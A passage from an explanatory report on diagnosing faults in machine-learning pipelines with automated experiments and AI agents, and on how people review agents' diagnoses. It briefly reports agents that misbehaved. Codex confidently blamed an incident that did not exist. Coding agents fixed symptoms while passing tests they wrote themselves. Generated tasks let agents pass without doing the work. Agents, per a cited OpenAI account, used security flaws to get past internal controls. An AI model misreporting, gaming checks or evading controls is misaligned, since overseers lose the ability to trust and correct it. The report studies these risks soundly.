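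## Testing a suspected cause by experiment

A program can count the patients who appear in both the training and test data, but the count doesn't show how much the overlap raised the test score. An engineer can measure that by removing those patients from the training data, retraining the model and comparing the scores. If the score hardly changes, something other than the overlap is the main problem. This experiment can show that a diagnosis is wrong even when it fits everything the auditor has already seen.

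Removing the shared patients also shrinks the training set, which could lower the score by itself. The engineer should therefore compare the result with a run that drops the same number of other patients.

An experiment can also help choose between rival causes. In the food-waste case, someone could have split the photographs again at random and rerun the drift check. If a careless split was the cause, the drift score should fall sharply. If the cause was instead that nearly every label was a different weight in grams, the score should stay near 0.88, the figure calculated earlier for a fair split. The experiment couldn't show whether a split by date was careless or deliberate, because the score would fall in both cases.

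### MLDebugger's search through past runs

Automating such experiments doesn't require a language model. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) presents MLDebugger, which finds the settings that make a pipeline fail. The tool treats each run as a list of settings, such as the dataset, the learning method and the library version, and counts the run as a failure if its score is below a threshold the user chooses.

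A combination of settings is a hypothetical root cause if it occurs in at least one failed run and no successful one. It is definitive if every possible run with that combination fails, considering only setting values that past runs have used. It is minimal if no smaller part of the combination is also definitive.

MLDebugger fits a decision tree to the past runs and picks a branch that contains only failures. It treats that branch's settings as the suspected cause, keeps them fixed, and varies everything else in new runs. If all the new runs fail, it reports those settings as the cause. If one succeeds, it refits the tree and tests another suspected cause. In the paper's example, a run succeeds if it scores 0.6 or more.

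| Run | Dataset | Learning method | Library version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Iris | Logistic regression | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Digits | Decision tree | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Iris | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | Digits | Gradient boosting | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Digits | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 7 | Iris | Decision tree | 2.0 | 0.1 |

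The first three runs already existed. The only failure among them used both gradient boosting and version 2.0 of the library, so reading alone could not have shown which one caused it. MLDebugger's first hypothesis was gradient boosting, which run 5 ruled out. Its second was version 2.0 of the library, and runs 6 and 7 failed as predicted. Two of the six possible runs with version 2.0 remained untested, so even this "definitive" cause was inferred from a sample of them.

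Lourenço and colleagues tested MLDebugger on pipelines for three Kaggle competitions, after establishing the true causes by trying the settings exhaustively. When it could run until it found a cause, that cause was always correct, but it made mistakes when it was limited to a few runs.

What counts as a cause depends on the threshold. For one competition, MLDebugger identified two learning methods as causes at a threshold of 0.4, and every method except random forests at a higher threshold.

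MLDebugger can identify a cause only if someone recorded it and it varied between runs. For example, it could identify a switch from monthly to weekly sales figures. It would miss a data leak in code that every run shares, and since leakage raises the score, it would count the leaking runs as successes. To find such a fault, an auditor needs a standard of correctness other than the score.

### Checking training against an independent reference

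*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models. Teams usually start from a released model and train it further with open-source frameworks, which divide the work among many GPUs. The loss, a measure of prediction error, can fall steadily even if the framework has loaded the model wrongly or is training it on the wrong text.

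Plumbline therefore checks each part of training separately, against a reference that the code under test did not produce. It checks the data by comparing every row with one built from the model's official chat template. It checks loading by first filling every parameter with NaN ("not a number"), so any parameter the loader skips is still NaN afterward. It checks exporting by training for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged, and then comparing the exported weights with the originals bit by bit.

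Most of these checks require an exact match, but a normal training step has no single exact answer because different hardware and software round numbers differently. The step check therefore allows for noise. It runs one training step in the framework and one in a separate implementation of the model, usually the code published with it. It then compares the gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. For each group of layers, it calculates

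s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The group fails if

s > 4 × max(F₁, F₂).

F₁ is the value of s between two runs of the same unchanged recipe, and F₂ is the value of s between low-precision and high-precision runs of the reference. If F₁ is 0.5% and F₂ is 1%, the check accepts differences of up to 4%.

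One fault that Wen and colleagues found gave some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash eight times their correct gradient, because the framework summed the contributions of eight GPUs twice. For those weights alone, s is 8 − 1 = 7, or 700%.

Smaller faults are harder to separate from noise. In tests with three models and three frameworks, the unchanged recipe differed by up to 3.44 times the larger noise floor when it had no known defect. Steps that failed because of a known defect differed by at least 4.35 times that floor. The limit of 4 separates the two groups, but the margin is small enough that another model could produce a false alarm or a miss.

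Noise is an even bigger problem when an engineer judges a change by the model's final accuracy. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical training runs differed by up to 2.9 percentage points despite fixed random seeds. A one-point improvement after a single rerun is therefore weak evidence that the engineer found the cause.

### The agent chooses the test but not the pass rule

A coding agent operates Plumbline, and a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem. The agent decides which checks to run, proposes causes and designs further tests. It can't change the rules for passing, which are fixed in each version of the system, so it can't dismiss a real fault as noise by loosening the limit.

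A check that can't complete its comparison never counts as a pass. If a limit might hide a fault, the check also plants that fault in a copy of its input and must detect it.

When something fails, Plumbline's agent narrows the search from the whole run to a GPU, a component, an operation and finally a line of code. At each level it uses the least resource-intensive test that could reject its current hypothesis. AidAI also tests its hypotheses and tries another cause when a test rules one out, but Plumbline's agent then reruns the failed job with one change to confirm the cause or the fix.

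### What Plumbline found

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues applied Plumbline to five newly released models and three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, counting a cause once for each framework it affected.

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text or labels differ from the official format | 12 | 11 | The model never learns to produce the marker that ends a reply |
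| A layer fails when GPUs share the work or under other settings | 14 | 6 | Some weights receive eight times their gradient |
| Training fails at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 | A run with a 67,877-token text runs out of memory |
| Weight updates disappear or go wrong | 7 | 4 | Rounding erases the update for 92% of the sampled weights that should change |
| A resumed run differs from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The optimizer loses its count of completed steps |
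| Conversion changes the model | 10 | 5 | The loader transposes some of the weight matrices |
| Jobs on several machines hang or don't start | 4 | 0 | Every GPU is busy but the first step never finishes |

Checks against a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. The agent noticed two others while reading code. Monitoring whole runs for stability was the first to find only one, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed as stable. Monitoring did better on the 29 problems that were not silent, finding 20 of them.

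A falling loss can mislead, as it did with the transposed matrices. When a framework loaded the model gpt-oss-20b, it swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices are square, so they still fitted after the swap. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which on the usual logarithmic scale means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in 26 million instead of about 23%. The loss then fell, and the run passed the stability checks, which don't judge the loss value itself. The agent found the error in the conversion code, and the step check confirmed it.

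The agent traced 50 of the 61 problems to particular code. Software maintainers have fixed or been told about 42 of them, so outsiders can scrutinize many of these findings. But the published results don't include recall or a false-positive rate, and they don't compare the agent with one that lacks these checks.

This is direct evidence about machine-learning pipelines, although a company that trains a fraud model on its own data has no official release to compare it with. Some of the checks would still work. For instance, saving and resuming a run should restore the same state, and a step with a learning rate of zero should leave the weights unchanged. To check data preparation, someone could write a slow, simple version of the code and compare its output with the pipeline's on a few hundred rows.

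### Tracing an out-of-memory error

One of the problems stopped a training run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight machines. Training had worked with rows of a few hundred tokens but ran out of memory with rows of up to 4,914 tokens.

The job's records showed that each GPU in the last stage had requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, more than twice its free memory. The logs did not include the name of the operation responsible. The size of the request suggested an operation whose memory use grows faster than linearly with row length.

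The agent ran the step check on one machine, rather than rerunning the job on all eight, and reproduced the error in about three minutes. The error also appeared under other ways of dividing the work. These results ruled out communication between the machines as the cause and left row length as the likely explanation.

Reading the code then led to the attention layer, which selects the earlier parts of a text that each token should use. While calculating gradients, the framework reserved memory for all the possible selections instead of just the chosen ones. For b rows of L tokens, each with n stored entries, this requires

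(b × L) × (b × n) × 512 values,

at two bytes per value. If n equals L, four rows of 400 tokens need about 2.4 GiB, but four rows of 4,914 tokens need about 368 GiB.

A small run on an ordinary processor confirmed that the code reserves this memory. Wen and colleagues then used the formula to calculate a row length from each of the 16 logged requests. After accounting for the allocator's rounding, every request matched a whole number of tokens exactly. In the one-machine test, each calculated length matched an actual row. In the eight-machine run, the largest was 4,914 tokens, the length of the longest row in the data. A wrong explanation would be very unlikely to fit that well. Finding the cause took about half an hour of one machine's time.

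### The same comparison for a served model

A reference can also help diagnose faults after training. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the software that runs trained language models for users. A fault in one such program, vLLM, lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on a benchmark by nearly 30% without any error message. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before discovering that vLLM restricted every layer to nearby text, when it should have restricted only some.

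Ekka gives the same prompts to the suspect program and a trusted one, and records the output of each component. A language model matches up the components, which can have different names and structures in the two programs. Ordinary code then finds the earliest component at which the outputs diverge and stay different. The error carries through to later components, so the largest difference could be far from the source of the error.

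On 17 real silent faults, Ekka included the faulty component in a list of up to three suspects in 80% of single attempts. Two general coding agents with the same language model did worse, even though they had the bug report, the code and a script that reproduced the fault. Each diagnosis cost about $30.

### Testing whether a failure recurs

If a cause is general, it should produce the same failure elsewhere. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with failures of AI agents. Suppose an agent calculates a total but never saves the report. It may tend to stop before the last step, or the calculation may have been unusually hard.

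ProbeAgent builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest. A task that requires saving a report about a spreadsheet might become one that requires saving the result of a database query. It then runs the same agent on them, and a language model judges whether the error happens again. Huang and colleagues attribute a failure to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with a minimum of three tasks.

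Of the 119 explanations tested, 94 had enough tasks for a verdict. Only 20 of those met the standard, while 26 recurred less often and 48 never recurred. An explanation that never recurs may still be right about the original failure, but it's a poor reason to change the agent.

New tests can also be faulty. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, trial runs rejected 349 candidates, and a language model that reviewed the rest rejected 638 more. The most common defect was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the work. Of 20 accepted tasks checked by hand, six still had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

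An experiment similar to ProbeAgent's is possible on machine-learning pipelines, which ProbeAgent does not test. If an auditor suspects that the code uses test rows to choose the input columns, an engineer can run the pipeline on data with random labels. A sound pipeline should score about as well as chance, while one with this leak will usually score higher.

### Removing the suspect

A simple way to test whether a machine is causing a fault is to remove it from the job. *SIGMA* (2025) describes Microsoft's software for training models on new kinds of AI chip, whose hardware faults are frequent and poorly documented. To locate a fault, one language-model agent proposes where it is, a second writes code to compare each machine with the others and with its own past behaviour, and a third decides whether the evidence is sufficient or the search should continue. The system then isolates the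 suspected machine and checks whether the job recovers.

In July 2025, a training job on 2,048 chips stopped because its loss had become NaN. The error spread so quickly that many machines reported it. The first comparison left seven suspect machines, and older logs and the timing of the errors then pointed to one of them. Isolating that machine confirmed the diagnosis.

This is a single success, and engineers were still using the loop offline as an aid. Rule-based detection cut the average time to recover a job from 2.5 hours to under ten minutes during the same months, so that improvement isn't evidence for the language-model agents. A restart alone can also clear an intermittent fault, and testing the isolated machine separately would help to rule out that explanation.

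Experiments of this kind are often inconclusive. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected the suspected mistake in failed runs by teams of AI agents and replayed each run three times from that point. Across 234 such tests on web and general-assistant tasks, the results supported the suspected cause in 49 cases, partly supported it in 16, refuted it in 46 and were inconclusive in 123.

Many of the inconclusive tests failed because the agents did not carry out the correction. In one, the correction was to jump to the end of a web page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. Similarly, if an engineer corrects a pipeline's dataset but the training job reads an old cached copy, the unchanged score does not rule out the suspected fault as the cause.

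### Faults that are hard to test

Some faults can't be checked against a trusted reference. The library that Plumbline uses had no independent implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so the step check could not show whether its layers were correct. If a framework uses the reference's own code, the comparison will also miss any mistake in that code. Companies will often lack a trusted reference for their data, because there may be no independent record of what a label should have been.

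Other faults are hard to reproduce. Gu and colleagues could include only 12 of the 36 candidate faults from their survey in their benchmark. Nine of the others involved models too large for their hardware, and seven required particular chips. Their 80% success rate therefore comes from faults that were relatively easy to reproduce.

Reruns at full scale also use a lot of compute. A six-hour run on 2,048 chips uses more than 12,000 chip-hours, so testing three suspected causes one after another would use about 37,000. Smaller experiments use less, but they may not reproduce the fault. *SIGMA* describes an instability that appeared only after 25,000 training steps and did not occur in smaller models. Another failure, caused by poor starting values for some of the weights, wasted 15 days of training and took 14 days to diagnose.

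The team later found a possible early sign of collapse. In a model that collapsed, the weights in the middle layers were much smaller than those in the layers before and after them. Four models that had trained successfully didn't show this pattern. In a later run, the pattern revealed a problem after 6,000 steps, well before the expected collapse at 30,000. Because so few models were examined, the pattern is a reason to investigate but not yet a proven test.

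### When the symptom goes but the cause remains

Suppose predictions get worse because the live system calculates customers' ages differently from the training code. Retraining the model on ages calculated by the live system might restore its accuracy, but the two calculations would still disagree, and the next model trained with the old code would have the same problem.

*Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) gives a clear example of such a repair in ordinary software. The mathematics library SymPy crashed because an earlier step had produced a plain zero where it needed a matrix of zeros. One coding agent converted the zeros just before the crash. Another, which had a record of the program's execution, corrected the step that produced them.

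*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) lists other repairs that leave the cause in place, such as fixing one part of a program that uses a faulty shared function while other parts that use it still fail. A machine-learning team would make the same mistake if it corrected the data from a faulty table inside one training job but left the table unchanged for every other job.

An agent can find the right file and still make the wrong repair. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 coding tasks that no agent had solved, although each had a simple solution. The best agents found the right file in all 12, but in 10 they fixed the symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how far the change should extend. Their repairs passed the tests that the agents had written themselves.

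A successful repair also doesn't prove that the diagnosis behind it was right. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* examined a sample of the diagnoses that had helped agents fix more bugs and found that about half contained no cause near the actual fault. Ma and colleagues found that several different corrections could each fix the same failed run, so a correction that works doesn't necessarily identify a unique cause.

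An engineer can test the diagnosis further by putting the suspected fault back into the repaired pipeline, which should make the symptom return. This test still can't distinguish the original fault from a later problem in the pipeline that passes on its effects. In the example of the customers' ages, comparing the two calculations on the same customers would show whether they still disagree, even if the model's accuracy has recovered.

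## When a person must still review the diagnosis

In the customer-age example, a program can show that the training code and the live system disagree, but it can't show which calculation the company wants. Someone who knows what the ages are used for has to decide that. A reviewer may face four kinds of task, each requiring different knowledge.

| Task | A question for the reviewer | What the reviewer needs |
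|---|---|---|
| Supply missing context | Are these labels dishes or weights in grams? | Knowledge that no artifact contains |
| Confirm a cause | Did the duplicate rows lower the score? | The evidence, and time to consider rival causes |
| Approve a risky change | May the auditor delete these rows and retrain tonight? | Knowledge of who else uses the data |
| Judge what counts as correct | Should the pipeline drop missing ages or fill them in? | The authority to set a rule |

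It is better to ask the reviewer separately whether the diagnosis is correct and whether the fix is safe. An engineer who clicks a single "approve" button may be sure that a table contains duplicate rows but not know whether another team's model depends on them.

### Why each task can need a person

Missing context contributes to many wrong diagnoses. Tran and colleagues link most of the errors in their cloud-incident test to sparse context and a lack of outside evidence. Sometimes the auditor needs more access rather than a person's help. *ARGUS*, a paper on a Kubernetes diagnostic tool, reports two failures that occurred because the tool had no credentials for the accounts it tried to inspect. A person has to help when nobody has written the missing fact down, which may have been the case with the meaning of the food-waste labels. The auditor can then ask one narrow question, and the team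 can add the answer to the knowledge base.

Confirming a cause takes more work, because a wrong diagnosis can be based on real events. Dalal and colleagues asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found connection errors in the logs of a checkout service and blamed the restart of another service 74 minutes earlier. Both events had happened, but the system was healthy by the time Codex was asked. A reviewer could have caught the mistake by checking whether the errors were still occurring.

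A correct diagnosis doesn't make the proposed repair safe. The Kubernetes tool named the right root cause in all ten of its test scenarios, and the six on-call engineers interviewed for *ARGUS* trusted its diagnoses but were sceptical of its recommended fixes. Their scepticism doesn't prove that the fixes were bad, but the paper reports the same contrast in its other two evaluations. *ARGUS* recommends treating proposing commands as a separate function that someone must explicitly authorise.

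Papapanagiotou (2025), in slides for a conference on keeping software services running, proposes a stricter rule. By default, agents have read-only access, and every change requires a preview of its effects, a reason, a ticket link and a person's confirmation.

Even a sound approval can go out of date if the data changes before the approved action happens. At LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, an approval may wait for minutes, and the record may change in that time. The software therefore rereads the record just before applying an approved change and rejects the change if the values are not the expected ones. A machine-learning team has the same problem if an engineer approves a retraining run and someone edits the training table before the run starts. The stricter version of LegalZoom's process also requires the approver and the proposer to be different people, but the company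 treats this rule as adjustable because it is hard for a small on-call team to follow.

In an early study, people auditing models with a language model's help had to judge what counted as correct. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, watched six practitioners each spend half an hour searching for failures in commercial models. Three audited a program that labels sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and three audited a question-answering bot. They could mark each result as a pass, a fail or "not sure".

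The people auditing the bot saved an average of 6.3 "not sure" results each, and those auditing the sentence classifier saved 1.6. In one of these, the classifier had labelled the sentence "She is a single mother who is working to support her children" positive. The task description didn't settle whether that was right, so more evidence about the classifier would not have helped. CrossAudit's ambiguous specifications caused the same problem. Whoever resolves such a case in a pipeline should write the answer down as a rule, which ordinary code may then be able to check.

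### How teams divide the decisions

In 2024, Meta described an early system that suggested which code change had caused a new problem but left every decision to the engineer. Conventional rules first cut thousands of recent changes to a few hundred. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on past investigations, then compared up to 20 changes at a time and picked the five most likely causes from each group. It repeated this until only five changes remained.

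Meta tested the system on past investigations, using only the information available when each one began. The five suggestions included the cause in 42% of cases. In the other 58%, an engineer who examined all five would have missed the cause and could have lost time on plausible changes that had not caused the problem.

Meta recognised that wrong suggestions could mislead engineers, so it designed the system to let them reproduce its results independently, and it withheld low-confidence answers. Withholding these answers improved precision, but the system helped with fewer investigations. The model is far weaker than current ones, but both precautions still make sense, provided that low-confidence answers are in fact more likely to be wrong.

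Agents now do more of the investigation themselves. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that handles alarms for a team working on Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The team runs the service that sends users' requests to models from several companies. When an alarm opens a ticket, the agent investigates with read-only access to the team's cloud accounts and posts a diagnosis. Each claim in the diagnosis links to the query that produced it.

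One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stopping partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had posted a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to a software bug or a change in capacity and recommended a next step. The engineer on call read it and chose what to do. In another case, two isolated groups of servers produced 96.5% of the errors in what had looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model.

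The Kiro team still requires a person to resolve tickets, change their severity, and review any fix the agent drafts. This is practical because 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information, so engineers have few actions to approve.

Engineers also correct the agent, and the system adds each correction to every later session, so the quality of the corrections matters. The program that collected them once accepted whatever text was pending, which added bad entries to the store of lessons. The team now has engineers review new playbooks much as they review code.

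Kiro's alarms come from the serving stage of machine learning, so the arrangement is more relevant to pipelines than one for an ordinary website. But the agent learns from an alarm that something is wrong, and a silent fault doesn't trigger one. Somarouthu's examples also come from the team's own account of its product and don't show how often the agent is right.

In Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking the training of language models, a human reviewer sets the task and approves the agent's plan before most of the checks run. The reviewer also decides on every critical change, such as an experiment outside the plan or a fix that alters what a check tests. When the agent runs out of hypotheses that a single job can test, the reviewer chooses the next step.

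Before the reviewer confirms a problem, a second agent reconstructs the finding from the raw records. Only confirmed problems reach the teams that train models. The 61 published problems all passed this review, so they don't show how many wrong findings the reviewer rejected.

Wen and colleagues are moving towards full automation. Each new check or procedure that the reviewer accepts becomes part of the next version of Plumbline, leaving fewer decisions for a person. This should work best for problems that recur. The agent is most likely to need help when a judgement isn't covered by any accepted procedure, as may happen with a new kind of model.

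Several reviewers can share the work. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, audited the system prompts of 88 AI products. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a model before a user starts talking to it. The audit labelled individual instructions as protective of users or problematic, in three rounds:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed passages and labels. Its instructions told it to include anything that might be relevant, because a missed passage would cost more than a false alarm.
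2. Six trained annotators accepted, rejected or changed the proposals and added passages that the model had missed. Each annotator worked on a share of the prompts.
3. Three experts reviewed what remained. They kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed.

The final dataset had 2,346 protective labels and 74 problematic ones. The experts set aside another 29 passages as a grey area. For example, one prompt let users override the product's default behaviour at any time, which gives them more control but may let them switch off protections. A fourth round of the same kind would not necessarily resolve such cases, because the disagreement is about what developers should allow.

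Lin and colleagues required unanimity because a wrong accusation could unfairly damage a product's reputation, but the rule also makes real problems easier to miss. For example, if three experts each recognised 90% of real problems independently, all three would agree on only 73%. The experts in the study discussed the cases together, so that figure doesn't describe their results. A machine-learning team might want unanimity before blaming an outside supplier for bad data, but it would be a poor rule for data leakage in a medical model, where a missed fault could do more harm than an unnecessary check.

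### Whether reviewers catch wrong diagnoses

AISPA's annotators saw the model's label and reason before making their own decisions. Most reviews of an auditor's output would work the same way, and they are useful only if the reviewer can still notice the auditor's mistakes.

A direct test would give engineers both right and wrong diagnoses of known pipeline faults and count how many of each they accepted. Neither DeepFix nor DataTrace includes such a test. Kwok and colleagues designed a form on which three experts would judge DataTrace's diagnoses and the evidence for them without seeing the automatic scores, but they have tried it only on 15 cases with simulated raters. They say the human study is incomplete.

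The closest evidence comes from Westermo, a Swedish company that makes network devices and tests their software every night. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues had GPT-5.4 diagnose two real test failures (*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, 2026). They tried two versions of the system, one with a single agent and one that divided the work among several. Six employees rated the four resulting reports and then discussed them for about 80 minutes.

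The ratings were slightly positive overall, but the reports received both the highest and the lowest scores for correctness, usefulness and trust. The employees preferred the single agent's report for one failure and the group's report for the other. Most noticed no systematic difference between the two versions.

The participants warned that a plausible but wrong conclusion could keep influencing an investigation after the engineer had put the report aside. One said that if the agent called something normal, "then you might not even think about looking there". They also found the agent's stated confidence hard to interpret, and nobody had calibrated it.

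The survey participants expected the reports to be most useful for less experienced colleagues and unfamiliar failures, but those are the cases in which a reader is least able to recognise a mistake. The survey recorded how correct the reports seemed to participants, so it can't show how often they accepted a wrong diagnosis. Its results suggest that an experiment with engineers should measure this.

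### What experiments in other fields found

Researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in other kinds of work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public and people at the US Military Academy at West Point identified something they saw and then received advice from an AI system. The rate of switching to follow wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other.

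In the harder rounds, the researchers hid one feature completely, so the participants couldn't check the advice by looking. An engineer is in the same position when a diagnosis cites a log that the engineer can't open. The experiment measured only the errors people made by following wrong advice, not what they overlooked because the AI system failed to mention it. The Westermo employee described the danger of such oversights.

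*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a much smaller effect in a medical trial where pathologists examined lung samples with and without the help of an image model. Their accuracy was higher overall with the model's help. It fell in 32 observations (0.6%), and in 12 of those (0.2% of all observations) the pathologist had adopted the model's error.

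These percentages include all the observations in which the model was right, so they don't show how often pathologists accept wrong advice. If the model were wrong in 2% of cases, for example, harm in 0.2% would mean that one in ten of its errors misled a pathologist. The model's accuracy may explain the low overall rate as much as the pathologists' care does. An engineer checking an auditor that is often wrong would have many more chances to accept an error.

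A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI's recommendation matched a pathologist's own wrong estimate, it reinforced the error, an effect the researchers called "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened this effect.

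An engineer and an LLM auditor could easily agree on a diagnosis without either having checked the data. Suppose the engineer suspects a bad data split because the last three failures had that cause, and the auditor suggests it because bad splits are often discussed in public text. Their agreement would feel like independent confirmation.

An engineer's opinion formed before seeing the auditor's diagnosis still has some value, because a team can compare the two. The experiments in which people made an initial judgement don't show how much more an engineer would be influenced by seeing the auditor's answer first. A team could test this by showing half of its reviewers the diagnosis immediately and the other half only the symptom and the evidence.

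*What's the Difference?* also cites research on clinical decisions in which non-specialists were especially likely to accept incorrect AI recommendations. If the same is true of engineers, a team should give the review to someone who specializes in the kind of fault diagnosed, rather than to whoever is free. A database engineer, for example, may be qualified to judge a faulty join but not a validation curve.

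### Whether cited evidence helps

The Westermo participants repeatedly said the evidence section was one of the most valuable parts of the reports because it directed them to relevant logs before they accepted or rejected the reported cause. They wanted direct links to those logs. When a report gave the wrong time for an event, the cited log was hard to find. When investigating a failure in the test software, they preferred to see the evidence before the root cause.

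This shows that evidence can make a diagnosis easier to check, but not that people catch more errors when they have it. Codex could have supported the incident it wrongly reported with links to real errors and a real restart. A reviewer who only opened the links would have found every event that Codex cited.

Evidence that an agent collects may also have little influence on its answer. In a small pilot, Kwok and colleagues repeated diagnoses while hiding pieces of the accepted evidence as the agent opened them. The agent changed its answer in only two of the 17 cases that it had originally answered correctly with enough evidence. It may have found the same information elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that the evidence was irrelevant. But a reviewer shouldn't assume that the list of files an agent inspected explains why it chose its answer.

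People also tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Rastogi and colleagues saw this confirmation bias in two participants who suspected that a bot was bad at simple arithmetic, saved the questions it got wrong, and ignored those it got right. Another participant looked for bias against Mormons by requesting only biased sentences about them, with no neutral ones for comparison. The study was small and the sessions were short, but the same habit would make an engineer confirm a wrong root cause.

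A reviewer can check a diagnosis better by first asking what they would expect to see if it were wrong. For example, if the auditor attributes a high test score to patients shared between the training and test data, the reviewer can look at the score on patients who appear only in the test data. If that score is just as high, it would count against the diagnosis. The auditor could prepare this comparison, but it should report the result even when it doesn't support the proposed cause.

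People and models can also make up for some of each other's mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI tested models trained to write critiques of computer code. Teams of people and critic models caught about as many bugs as the models alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. This result supports using a person to filter out an auditor's false alarms, but it gives less reason to expect a person to find faults the auditor missed, especially if the auditor's report determines where the person looks.

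### Should an agent respond first?

All of these arrangements assume that a person will see the diagnosis. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that for most incidents nobody should have to. Tane contends that companies limit their alarms mainly to protect the attention of the engineers who take turns responding to them, and that agents remove the need for this limit. In Tane's view, agents should investigate every alarm, fix what they can, and page an engineer only when a problem is new to the agents, with the evidence already assembled.

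Tane also wants agents to investigate many weak signals that companies now ignore, such as a 3% rise in response time. When an agent can fix the cause, it would either run an automated repair or propose a code change, with evidence, for an engineer to accept or reject. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent already working as a first responder. When about 44 tests on a new service stopped running, an engineer asked Claude, and it found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a new setting that morning.

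In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) agrees that agents will fix many problems, but he worries about incidents that an agent tries to fix and can't. By the time people step in, the agent may have made several changes that worsened the problem. They would then have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and how they interact. They might also have to stop the agent from making more changes while they work.

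Hochstein's prediction draws on accidents in which complicated control systems behaved unexpectedly, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He also cites OpenAI's account of agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal controls. These cases show that such failures are possible, but not how often an agent on call would cause one. Tane gives no failure rate either, and he is building a product based on his proposal.

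Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can recognise that it is stuck. The earlier results support Hochstein, since the models in the cloud-incident test almost always named a cause, but most of their diagnoses were wrong. Newer agents with more evidence should do better. Even so, a team could page a person after a fixed number of failed repairs instead of relying on the agent to ask for help. Ordinary code can count the attempts and then revoke the agent's permission to make changes.

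Machine-learning pipelines add a difficulty that neither author discusses. An alarm will often keep sounding after a bad repair to a website, but after a bad repair to a silent fault, a pipeline may run normally and produce different wrong results. An agent could then close the ticket, and nobody would have a reason to reopen it. Letting an agent restore yesterday's model is therefore safer than letting it edit the training data, because a team can easily reverse the restoration but may not notice that it needs to reverse the edit.

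Most of the weak signals will have no fault behind them, so many of the agent's flags will be false. Tane's proposed agent would close false alarms and attach its reasoning. If it mistakenly closes a ticket about a real fault, no engineer will see it, so someone should regularly check a random sample of closed tickets.

Tane suggests that teams test the idea on their noisiest alarm. For two weeks, an agent with read access posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent didn't. This test is safe and takes little effort, but it would tend to make the agent look more reliable than it is. The engineer sees the agent's answer first and may be influenced by it. A noisy alarm is also usually false. If 98 of 100 alarms are false, a program that always reports "no problem" would be right 98 times.

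The test would be more informative if the engineers wrote down their conclusions before reading the agent's, and if the team included some alarms with known faults. The team could then measure how many real faults the agent closed.

### When a review is worth its cost

A team with many diagnoses can't review all of them equally carefully. A simple calculation can help it choose. Let p be the probability that a diagnosis is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, r the probability that the reviewer catches an error, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With one, it is c + (1 − r)(1 − p)L. The review is worth its cost if

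r(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs $2,000 in wasted training, a reviewer catches 70% of errors, and a review takes $150 of an engineer's time. If the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, the review saves 0.7 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $280 on average and is worth doing. If it has a 95% chance, the review saves only $70. The break-even point is

p = 1 − c/(rL),

or about 89%. All the numbers here are illustrative, and the next table changes some of them.

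| Situation | p | r | L | Expected saving | Worth $150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diagnosis | 80% | 70% | $2,000 | $280 | Yes |
| More reliable diagnosis | 95% | 70% | $2,000 | $70 | No |
| Reliable diagnosis, expensive mistake | 95% | 70% | $50,000 | $1,750 | Yes |
| Ordinary diagnosis, easily misled reviewer | 80% | 30% | $2,000 | $120 | No |

The third row shows why a team might let an auditor open tickets freely but require approval before it deletes data, even if the team is equally confident in both diagnoses. The last row shows why review quality matters. If reviewers tend to accept whatever the auditor reports, they may catch too few errors to justify the time spent on review.

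A second reviewer adds less than the first. In the ordinary case, two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91%, so the second would save another $84, less than the $150 it costs. If both read the same persuasive explanation, they will probably miss some of the same errors, and the second will save even less. LegalZoom's second person makes more sense when a change has a large L.

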